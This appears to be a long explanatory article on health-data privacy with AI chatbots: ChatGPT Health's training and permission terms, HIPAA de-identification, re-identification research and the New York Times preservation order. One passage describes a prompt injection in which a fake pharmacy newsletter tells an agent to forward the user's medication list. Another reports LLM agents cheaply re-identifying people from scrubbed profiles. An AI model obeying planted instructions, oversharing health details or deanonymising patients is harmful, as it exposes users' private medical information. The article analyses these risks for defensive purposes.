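| Training on the synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use them | No | No | Depends on the user's setting |
| Training on other health chats | No, if inside the health space | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting |
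| Memories from health chats | Stay in the health space | Can carry over to other chats | Can carry over to other chats |
| Permission to use the records | Automatic within the health space | ChatGPT asks each time by default | Usually automatic (since September 14) |

The new training terms probably date from November, or from October at the earliest. An earlier version of the help page, published after OpenAI changed the permissions in September, still had the July wording. Up to October 30, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the September change but don't mention health conversations and training. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the service's extension to Android, the desktop app and its personal agents on the same day as the new notice.

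The notice doesn't distinguish between new conversations and those people had under the July promise. If OpenAI trained on the older conversations, it would risk the kind of deception claim that GoodRx faced, though there is no evidence that it has done so. OpenAI says only that it "may" email or notify users about material changes, so some people could still be relying on the terms they read in July.

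Washington State's My Health My Data Act may limit what OpenAI can do with this information in that state, since OpenAI acknowledges in the notice that the act may cover some of it. A model can answer a question about warfarin without later training on it, so the training would probably need the user's consent under the act. It seems doubtful that a setting the user has to turn off counts as consent.

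### What ChatGPT knows and when it may use it

ChatGPT can receive prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs and other medical records through a connected account. OpenAI also collects what people type about their symptoms, medicines, family history and the care they are seeking. Users can correct the conditions, medicines and family history listed in their health profile, but the corrections don't change the hospital's own records.

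Many people in the Oxford trial didn't know what to mention. Connected records could help patients like them, because ChatGPT could find the warfarin in the hospital record. It can also send updates when a new record arrives, so it might detect the antibiotic before the patient asks. This would help only if the patient had connected the walk-in clinic as well as the hospital, and the prescription synced before the patient took the first tablet.

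The records can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after a patient has stopped taking it, and asks users to tell ChatGPT about changes. Such a record would probably have listed Bowen Wan's lamotrigine at the full dose throughout the taper.

OpenAI has twice changed when ChatGPT must ask permission to use connected health data. In January, ChatGPT could refer to the data automatically, but only inside the health space. The July relaunch made the data available in every chat, and ChatGPT asked before using it unless the user had chosen to always allow it. On September 14, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to a setting called "Allow low-risk actions". Under this setting, ChatGPT uses the data whenever it seems relevant and asks only about sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. According to OpenAI, more than 70% of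 Health users had already chosen to skip the permission prompts.

That is a reasonable argument for convenience, but without a prompt, a patient who asks for a restaurant may not realise that ChatGPT is about to use their medical records in the conversation. This has mattered more since November, because OpenAI can now train on conversations that refer to the records. ChatGPT can bring a blood test into a chat, and OpenAI can then train on that chat, without the patient making a new choice at either step. Patients can restore the prompts by choosing "Always ask" in the plugin settings.

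With memory on, ChatGPT may save facts from a conversation, including health information, and use them in later ones. OpenAI says it doesn't create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations that use the records. If the patient discusses a warfarin result, ChatGPT could remember that they take a blood thinner and mention it weeks later in a chat about a skiing holiday. Under the notice, users can choose to exclude both memories and conversations from training.

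Patients can turn memory off, keep health conversations in a project with its own memory, or use a temporary chat, which creates no memories. A standard temporary chat can't use plugins, so it can't access connected records. Since late August, users have been able to choose a personalised temporary chat that does use plugins, but they must choose it at the start. If they save the chat, it becomes a regular chat, and their usual memory and training settings apply. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October, hide a conversation from someone who picks up the phone but don't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI can train on it.

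### After the patient disconnects the hospital

Suppose the patient connected their hospital account, asked about the antibiotic, had ChatGPT email the answer to their daughter, and disconnected the account a month later. The table shows where information about the warfarin may remain.

| Place | What it may contain | After disconnecting |
|---|---|---|
| Records synced to OpenAI | The prescription and blood test results | OpenAI deletes them within 30 days |
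| Chat history | "Your last test was in range, but this antibiotic could change that" | Stays until the patient deletes the conversation |
| Memory | "Takes a blood thinner" | Probably stays until the patient deletes the memory |
| Health profile | Warfarin, if the patient typed it in | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Email | The message to the daughter | Stays in both mailboxes |
| A trained model | Anything it learned from the conversation | The patient has no practical way to remove it |
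| The hospital | The original record | No change |

The first two rows can contain the same fact, because a blood test result that ChatGPT quotes in an answer becomes part of the conversation. Under the November training terms, OpenAI won't train on the laboratory record, but it may train on a sentence in the conversation that repeats it. OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from users' chats, which should make a model less likely to repeat the result to a stranger.

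In its first help page, OpenAI warned that disconnecting an account would not remove details from health chats or health memories. The current page has a similar warning for chats but not for memories. A patient who wants to remove everything should therefore disconnect the account, delete the conversations and memories, and check the health profile. Deleting a conversation can take up to 30 days, and a court can order OpenAI to keep it longer.

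Other companies may also have copies of the data. In January, OpenAI named b.well as the partner that connected it to American healthcare providers, and said that disconnecting would delete the patient's records from b.well too. The July announcement, the current help page and the November notice do not name such a partner. Under the notice, OpenAI may disclose data to vendors that provide hosting, customer service, safety monitoring and similar services, and they may use it only for that work. OpenAI may also disclose data to comply with the law, to prevent fraud, to protect people's safety or its own rights, or as part of a business deal such as a merger. It says it does not sell personal data.

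### When the assistant can also send and buy things

The people who run a chatbot or have access to the account may learn from it that the patient takes warfarin. If the chatbot can also send email, fill in forms and search other services, it can reveal this to anyone it contacts. In September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and use the apps a user has connected, and it is now making ChatGPT Health available in them.

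The simplest danger is that the assistant shares too much while trying to be helpful. If the patient asks it to arrange Tuesday morning off work for a blood test, a good message to the manager would say only that the patient has an appointment. A more detailed message might mention warfarin, which would reveal a heart condition the patient had kept private. Searches can also reveal health information. People on warfarin often try to keep their vitamin K intake steady, so asking a restaurant service for dishes low in vitamin K could suggest that the customer takes it.

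An attacker could also exploit the assistant through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. A message that looks like a pharmacy newsletter might include an instruction to forward the user's medication list. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same input, so it can follow the attacker's text as if the user had written it.

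OpenAI describes three safeguards. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, additional checks compare the disclosure with what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. Finally, OpenAI has testers attack these protections in exercises focused on connected health data, and uses the findings to improve them.

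The first check should work best against the false newsletter, because the patient never asked to forward anything. It is less useful when the request is vague. "Sort out Tuesday with my manager" could seem to justify an explanation, and the software would have to judge how much the patient wanted to explain. A confirmation screen helps only if it shows the exact text and the patient reads it. OpenAI doesn't give the results of its exercises in the announcement or the help page, so outsiders can't tell how often the safeguards fail.

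Purchases have a stricter rule. According to OpenAI's Slovak-language release notes, *Poznámky k vydaniu* (2026), a dot can pay only after the user has reviewed the seller, items, total and card, then approved the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. This protects the user's money more than their privacy, since the review doesn't include what the dot told the seller while shopping.

ChatGPT also can't write to the hospital's records or to Apple Health. If it wrongly concludes that the patient has stopped taking warfarin, the mistake doesn't reach the record doctors use. This limit is stronger than a confirmation prompt because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

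Each new way of reaching an agent can also add another company that handles the user's messages. Some Pro subscribers can now text their dot through a provider called Linq. The texting version shares its memory and plugins with the one in the app. A texted reminder about a warfarin test would therefore pass through Linq as well as OpenAI and the phone network.

### The case for each change, and the objections

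OpenAI gave up the separate health space because people didn't use it enough. More than 70% of health conversations among those with access took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that a member of OpenAI's health team told reporters it was "hard for people to separate their health from the rest of their life". This is a good reason to let people use their records in any chat, since a protected space does little to protect someone who asks about warfarin outside it.

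But convenience doesn't explain the November change, because between July and November users could refer to their records anywhere and still keep those conversations out of training.

OpenAI says the new terms are meant to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's network of physicians, told reporters that the company has to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified". Real conversations would probably help, because patients describe such situations every day. OpenAI may also have little left to learn about emergencies from its existing tests, because it says its latest models correctly recommend emergency care in them more than 99% of the time. The outside triage test of ChatGPT Health found far worse results, which suggests that the company does need more realistic material.

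The company could have asked users to volunteer their conversations about medical records. It would have received fewer conversations, and the people who agreed might have differed from those who didn't, but everyone who contributed would have known about it. The company's figures suggest how much the default matters. More than 70% of users had chosen to skip the permission prompts, so up to 30% had not, and new users who want the prompts must now find a setting to turn them on.

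Sara Geoghegan of EPIC warned in January that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, and OpenAI changed them ten months later. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Axios that each company sets its own rules for collecting, using, sharing and storing health data. Patients therefore have to compare policies company by company. *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026) compares those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replika.

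*A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use the tool as long as they show him the conversation. Dale also advises them to think carefully before sharing records with tools outside HIPAA. Showing the doctor the chat is sensible because it would have exposed Wan's taper and could reveal that ChatGPT had relied on an old medication list. But it doesn't affect what OpenAI may do with the conversation.

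### The versions for hospitals, and a rival

OpenAI doesn't offer a business associate agreement for Health in ChatGPT and says the service is not for clinical use. It directs hospitals, insurers and their contractors to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which it says support HIPAA compliance. OpenAI said in the first help page that ChatGPT for Healthcare's support includes business associate agreements.

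The agreement makes OpenAI's promises much harder to change. Before OpenAI could train on a hospital's notes, the hospital would have to agree to new terms rather than just be given a new notice, and those terms would still have to comply with HIPAA.

HIPAA doesn't provide for business associate agreements with individual patients, but a company can still offer them similar terms. OpenAI could promise to keep people's connected data under the terms that applied when they connected it, unless they actively accept new ones. That would answer most of Geoghegan's objection, and OpenAI could still ask people to share conversations for training.

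Meta's promise to keep health topics out of its advertising depends on the subject of a conversation, while OpenAI's firmest promises depend on where the information came from. For example, OpenAI's promises cover a prescription synced from a hospital but not the same prescription typed into a chat. Meta's approach could protect people who never connect a medical record, if its software correctly identifies health topics. OpenAI's approach is easier to apply consistently but leaves out much of what patients tell a chatbot.

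Even the clinical products have limits on what staff should enter. Since September 1, eligible American users of ChatGPT for Clinicians have been able to search public sources on medicines, clinical trials and medical research through a plugin with nine apps. The apps are read-only and have no access to patient charts, but a doctor could still type a patient's name into a search and send it to a public source. OpenAI therefore tells clinicians not to include protected health information in these searches. To look up a drug interaction, for example, a doctor needs only the names of the two drugs.

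## Removing identity from a clinical note before sending it

A doctor with a harder question than whether two drugs interact may be tempted to paste the whole clinical note into a chatbot, and hospital staff sometimes send far more than one note. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, 2026).

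A hospital can reduce the danger by de-identifying a note, which means removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably link it to the patient. HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified information, so the hospital can send it to any AI company without a business associate agreement or the patient's consent. HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains even when a hospital follows the rule.

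### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

The rule, which appears in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, offers two routes. Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove:

- names
- places smaller than a state
- dates, apart from the year
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
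- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and network (IP) addresses
- fingerprints, voiceprints and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The list covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify the patient from what is left. For example, removing a name isn't enough if the hospital knows the patient is still described in the note as a former president of the state university.

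Some details can stay in a less precise form. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and otherwise must replace them with 000. It can give a patient's exact age up to 89, but must group everyone older as "90 or older". It must also hide a birth year that would reveal such an age, so a 92-year-old's note from 2026 could say only "born in 1936 or earlier".

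HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode is unique for more than half of US residents. Giving only the year of birth instead of the full date, and three digits of the postcode instead of five, lowers that share to about 0.04%.

The second route, Expert Determination, has no checklist. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient, and must document the analysis. The expert has to consider what other information the recipient could reasonably get, so a note might be safe to send to one contractor but not to publish online.

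HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk of identifying someone. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 0.09 used by Ontario's privacy commissioner, which is roughly the chance of picking the right person when eleven people match the same record. HHS also doesn't require an expert's determination to have an expiry date, but some experts set one because technology and the available public data change.

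### The warfarin note, line by line

The table applies Safe Harbor to an invented note about the warfarin patient's return to the clinic after starting the antibiotic.

| Original note | After Safe Harbor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Ellery, born 14 March 1959, aged 67 | Born 1959, aged 67 | The name, day and month must go |
| Record no. 4471820, phone 937-555-0142 | Nothing | Both numbers are on the list |
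| 18 Cobbler Lane, Dayton, Ohio 45402 | Ohio, 454 | The state and a well-populated three-digit area can stay |
| Retired county sheriff | Retired | Few people have held the job |
| Daughter Anna collects prescriptions | Daughter collects prescriptions | Relatives' names must go |
| Warfarin 5 mg daily for irregular heartbeat | No change | No identifier |
| Kidney function mildly reduced | No change | No identifier |
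| Warfarin blood test in range, 9 November 2026 | Warfarin blood test in range, 2026 | Test dates count as dates |
| Dr Osei started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for bladder infection, 23 November 2026 | Dr Osei started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for bladder infection, 2026 | Clinicians' names can stay |
| New bruising on both arms, 27 November 2026 | New bruising on both arms, 2026 | Only the year can stay |

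A model can still answer the main question, because the note contains both drugs and the reason for each. The note also includes the patient's age and kidney function. None of the lines that identify Robin Ellery would have changed the advice about the interaction.

A cautious hospital would remove Dr Osei's name too, since it could reveal which clinic the patient visited. HHS neither requires nor forbids this. Under its guidance, if an intake note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", and it isn't clear whether the patient lives there or had a car accident there, the words can stay.

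### Keeping the order of events

The scrubbed note has a serious gap: the only date on every line is "2026", so it doesn't show whether the in-range warfarin blood test came before or after the antibiotic. A normal result after four days of both drugs would be somewhat reassuring. But this test was done two weeks before the first antibiotic tablet, so it can't show whether the drugs are interacting, and a patient with new bruises needs another test that day. A model given only the scrubbed note could easily miss this.

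Some tools solve the problem by moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, with a different number for each patient. Here the software has moved Robin Ellery's dates back by 100 days.

| Event | Real date | Safe Harbor | Shifted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test in range | 9 November 2026 | 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
| Antibiotic started | 23 November 2026 | 2026 | 15 August 2026 |
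| New bruising | 27 November 2026 | 2026 | 19 August 2026 |

Shifting the dates keeps the gaps of 14 and four days and hides the real dates, but a single clue can undo it. If the note also records that the bruising appeared "the day after Thanksgiving", a reader can work out that 19 August stands for 27 November and recover every other date.

It isn't clear whether shifted dates satisfy Safe Harbor. HHS says that parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers must be removed, and it describes replacing true values with nearby false ones as a method for experts. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool that shifts dates and replaces names with invented ones, does not claim to meet the Safe Harbor standard. But *CURA* (2026) describes MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records, as de-identified under Safe Harbor even though its curators shifted the dates. A hospital that wants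 to be sure could ask an expert. It could also replace the dates with "day 1", "day 15" and "day 19", which keeps the order without giving any dates.

HIPAA also allows a "limited data set", which keeps real dates, towns and full postcodes but drops names, phone numbers and most other direct identifiers. It still counts as protected health information. The hospital can share it only for research, public health or its own operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. It therefore suits a study of warfarin interactions but not a quick question to a public chatbot.

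### How software finds identifiers

Removing identifiers by hand is too slow for thousands of notes, so hospitals use three main kinds of software. Rule-based software searches for patterns, such as the ten digits of a phone number, or checks words against lists of names and places. Taggers are smaller AI models trained on notes in which people marked the identifiers. Language models are given the note and written instructions, and can often recognise an identifier from its context.

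A hospital that sends a note to an outside language model to have the identifiers removed has already disclosed them. It therefore needs either a business associate agreement with the provider or a model that runs on its own computers.

Researchers measure these tools by recall, the share of identifiers that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its removals that were identifiers. Low recall exposes patients, while low precision deletes medical content, which for a drug question could include the name of the drug, such as warfarin.

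*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several tools on intensive-care nursing notes containing 889 identifiers, all realistic fakes that had replaced the originals. The language model was Google's Gemma 4, running on a single workstation.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Identifiers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, trained tagger and language model | 98.9% | 54.3% | 10 |
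| Rules and language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 31 |
| deid (rules, with lists made for these notes) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 24 |
| Stanford/Penn (trained tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 35 |
| Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 76 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained model) | 32.9% | 59.2% | 597 |

The combination in the first row missed the fewest identifiers because the tagger caught place names that the language model missed. Nearly half of what the combination removed wasn't an identifier, but these mistakes amounted to only 0.57% of the remaining text, compared with 7.8% for Philter.

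When Burkin asked the language model which of its own findings were real, it rejected so many true identifiers that recall fell by about 25 percentage points. The model did better when it reviewed only the tagger's findings and could not reject places or organisations.

Identifiers were much easier to find in short questions. Both combinations and the Stanford/Penn tagger found more than 99.6% of them in search queries that another language model wrote to resemble what a clinician might type. Real queries are probably messier. The nursing notes all came from one Boston hospital, so the detection rates for those notes may not apply elsewhere.

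Other tests confirm that a tool's results depend on where the notes come from. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), trained taggers reached 0.99 for both recall and precision, but they had been trained on similar notes. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a tagger found only 39% of the names in an unfamiliar kind of nursing note, while dictionary tools found 97%. Places can also be hard for language models to find, and none of the four models in *SHIELD* (2026) found more than 66% of them.

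Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, found that some of these misses happen because the identifiers are specific to one hospital. They tested eight language models on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. Of the 211 identifiers it missed in one run, 61 were local details such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a hospital building. When the team added these categories to the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61, but it also removed more medical text.

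The models also found identifiers that people had missed. They removed 414 items that were not in the human answer key, and each removal counted as an error. An expert reviewed 49 of these items and judged all of them to be real identifiers. The published precision is therefore probably too low. The recall could be wrong in either direction, because nobody knows how many identifiers both the annotators and the models missed. The team also counted hospital names and buildings more strictly than HHS's Newark example might suggest, so a miss in this test wouldn't always break the rule.

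### Why 99% recall can still expose many notes

A hospital needs to know how many notes still contain an identifier, which recall alone doesn't show. Suppose a tool catches each identifier with probability 0.99, and a note holds 20. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of notes keep at least one identifier. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

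| Recall | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 59 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 18% | 56% | 91% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

The last column is realistic for long documents, since the hospital discharge summaries in Burkin's study contained an average of 59 identifiers each. A tool would need a recall of about 99.95% to leave an identifier in only 1% of notes with 20 identifiers.

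Misses aren't independent. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears, so the misses tend to fall in fewer notes than the table suggests, but one of them may show the same name six times. Some misses also matter less than others. A leftover date usually reveals much less than a name, and dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes.

Replacing identifiers with believable false ones gives some protection when the software misses a real one, because a reader can't easily tell which names are real. If the software leaves blanks instead, any name still in the note is obviously real. However, the false names must not confuse the model. If the patient's name changes halfway through a note, the model could treat it as a note about two people.

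### Identifying people from scrubbed text

Even if software removed every direct identifier from a note, such as names and addresses, the remaining medical details could still identify the patient. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital records that Washington State had released without names or addresses. Researchers matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records. A local newspaper report of a crash can give a person's age, injuries and hospital, and all three may also be in the record.

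In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model can infer from ordinary notes. They used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, whether the area was rich or poor, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. They searched a database for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

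The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, which isn't surprising, because Safe Harbor allows words like "she" and "prostate" to stay in a note. When predicting a patient's borough, the model scored 78 with scrubbed notes and 83 with the originals, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so scrubbing removed little of the information about where patients lived. It scored 59 from the diagnosis alone.

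The chance of identifying a patient is the chance of finding the right group multiplied by the chance of picking the right person from it. For example, an attacker who finds the right group 34% of the time and then has to choose among 100 people succeeds 0.34% of the time, or for about one patient in 300. This was the best rate the team achieved, and it was 37 times the rate for an attacker who always guessed the most common answer.

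The risk depends on who the attacker is. The test gave the attacker the hospital's complete patient database and identified notes for training the model, and few outsiders have either. Philter may also have made the attack easier by leaving identifiers in the notes, since it missed 8.5% of them in Burkin's nursing notes. Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. That estimate isn't convincing, because the attack covered only about 17,000 patients, and an attacker searching the whole country would find many more people matching each guess.

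But the team's attacker also picked at random, while a real one could keep looking. AI agents that search the web make this cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 people who had linked their Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn, then asked an agent to identify them. It identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, for $1 to $4 per profile. It also appeared to succeed with 9 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI.

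Lermen and colleagues point out that their test profiles were easier to identify than most, since people who link their accounts aren't trying to hide. Scientists also publish papers about the projects they describe in interviews. Robin Ellery's warfarin prescription probably isn't on the web, so an agent would have less to match. An unusual job, a rare disease or an accident that made the news would give it more.

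These agents can still identify people after names are removed. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), researchers masked the names in a sample of transcripts that agents had already identified, and 85.3% could still be identified by at least one agent. That rate applies only to people who were already identifiable, so it is better evidence of the weakness of masking than of the risk to a typical patient. Restricting the agents may help, but *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that safeguards against linking clues can also make agents worse at legitimate work.

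Andreas Maier and colleagues are much more optimistic. They ran fifteen detectors on German clinical text and measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that when enough detectors are combined, replacing the identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe". This doesn't directly contradict the New York results, because combining detectors solves the problem of missed names, while Jiang and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the diagnosis and the rest of the story reveal.

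Under current HHS guidance, knowing about studies like these doesn't by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge" that a recipient could identify its patients. The hospital would have that knowledge if someone told it that the recipient had a way to identify them. This keeps Safe Harbor simple, but it also lets a hospital follow the checklist without testing whether an AI agent can identify patients from the resulting note.

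A hospital could choose to test whether a note still identifies the patient before sending it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a simulated attacker that compares each note with a database and produces a shortlist designed to include the true patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can remove more details or decide not to send the note. The test is only as good as the simulated attacker, so the hospital would have to repeat it as models improve.

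### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in Europe

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. European law has no checklist like Safe Harbor for deciding this. Data is pseudonymous if identifying the person requires extra information, such as a list matching codes to names, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. The GDPR applies to pseudonymous data but not to anonymous data.

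Suppose a hospital replaces "Robin Ellery" with "Patient 5821" and keeps a list matching names to codes. In the United States, the note can still count as de-identified if the code isn't based on the patient's details and the hospital shares neither the list nor the method. In Europe, the hospital would still be handling personal data, so it would need a legal basis for sending the note, and the patient would keep rights over it.

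It is less certain whether the GDPR applies to the AI company that receives the note. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that can't reasonably identify the people in it. A company without the hospital's list could argue that the GDPR doesn't cover its copy. Cheap web-searching agents weaken this argument because they give the company another way to identify someone. The hospital must still tell patients who will receive their data.

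### Sending less

For a drug question, a doctor can avoid most of these problems by writing a new message instead of cleaning the old note. For example, the doctor could write, "Patient aged 65 to 69, on warfarin, mildly reduced kidney function. Is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole safe?" The message includes age because it affects the risk of bleeding, and kidney function because it affects the dose of the antibiotic. If the patient has already started the antibiotic, the doctor can add "four days ago, now bruising", which gives the order of events without dates.

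Removing identity from a clinical note before sending it is data minimisation, and HIPAA applies a similar principle to many disclosures of identifiable information. A hospital must limit these disclosures to what is reasonably necessary for the purpose, and can't send an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so.

Even a short message can narrow the field considerably. The numbers in this table are invented, for a hospital with 200,000 patients.

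| What the message reveals | Patients who match |
|---|---|
| Takes warfarin | 4,000 |
| Also aged 65 to 69 | 700 |
| Also has mildly reduced kidney function | 150 |
| Also took this antibiotic in 2026 | 12 |
| Also started it on 23 November | 1 |

*PrivMeSA* (2026) uses this kind of count to measure privacy, and treats a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people match. By that standard, the message is acceptable until the doctor adds the date. Only someone with access to the hospital's records could match the message to the patient, but that might include an insurer or a hacker. Naming a drug for a very rare disease could be enough to make the patient re-identifiable.

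Sending a message also discloses information that isn't in its text, such as the sender's network address, which is on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. A patient's personal account identifies them to the company, however carefully they word the question. A doctor's account identifies the doctor instead, which is a good reason for the hospital to send such questions through a shared service.

The main drawback is that the sender has to know which facts matter. A doctor who leaves out an allergy to sulfa drugs could get a dangerous answer, and members of the public often left out relevant facts in the Oxford trial. *PrivMeSA* describes a possible solution. A local model keeps the patient's full record and consults remote models, which can request more details. A remote model could request the patient's allergies and receive a one-word reply instead of the whole note. Each reply reduces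 the number of patients who match the disclosed details, so the local software has to track that number over the whole conversation.

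## Session-only processing and the order to keep deleted chats

A doctor who sends an AI company only two drug names and an age range still leaves a record there and has to trust the company to delete it. For more than four months in 2025, a federal court in New York barred OpenAI from deleting such records because of a lawsuit unrelated to health.

### The order of May 13, 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they copied its articles to build their AI models. Other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence, because some might reproduce their articles, but OpenAI routinely deleted many chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all records of ChatGPT's output that it would normally delete from then on, according to a later motion by the publishers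 (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The order applied even to chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains which products the order affected. Zero data retention, in the last row, is a contractual setting under which an AI provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering.

| Product | OpenAI's usual rule | Under the order |
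|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | OpenAI had to keep it |
| ChatGPT Team | Erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The employer or school decides how long to keep chats | Exempt |
| API, which other companies' apps use | Removes questions and answers from its logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
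| API with zero data retention | Never stores questions or answers | Nothing to keep |

The order also covered temporary chats, as Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, points out.

Suppose that in June 2025 the patient on warfarin had used a small medication app that stored nothing itself but sent each question to OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI would normally have removed the question from its logs by July. The order would have required OpenAI to keep it, even though the patient had never opened an OpenAI account and the app's developer had no part in the lawsuit.

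The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep new chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers named, most of them news sites. The agreement gives no date for deleting any of these chats.

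OpenAI says the stored chats date from April to September 2025. The range probably starts before the May 13 order because a chat awaiting deletion that day could already have been 30 days old. The company says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the chats.

OpenAI may not have kept everything it should have. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish the company, alleging among other things that it had continued to delete chats after the order. Wang had said in February that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false". A patient who deleted a chat that summer therefore can't be sure whether it still exists.

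### Handing over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read a large sample of chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on January 5, 2026.

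According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI drew it from chats it had kept in the ordinary course of business, not from the deleted chats it had set aside. The people in the sample were exposed mainly because they had never deleted any chats.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's answers, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. If about 10% of the sample concerned someone's health, as in the Rutgers panel, that would be some 2 million chats. OpenAI also argued, in a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

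The judges replied that chats containing no news articles can still be relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends on what people generally use ChatGPT for. They also said users were protected because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the company had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the data. Stein distinguished the chats from secret wiretaps in an earlier case, because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The same reasoning would apply to a patient who typed in a list of medicines.

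To remove identifying details, OpenAI made more than 19 billion redactions in the sample it delivered in December 2025. Wang put this at over a thousand per chat and called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers say this version still hides some of their own names and web addresses. Their complaint is about text that OpenAI removed by mistake, and the filings don't show how many patients' names or other identifiers it failed to remove.

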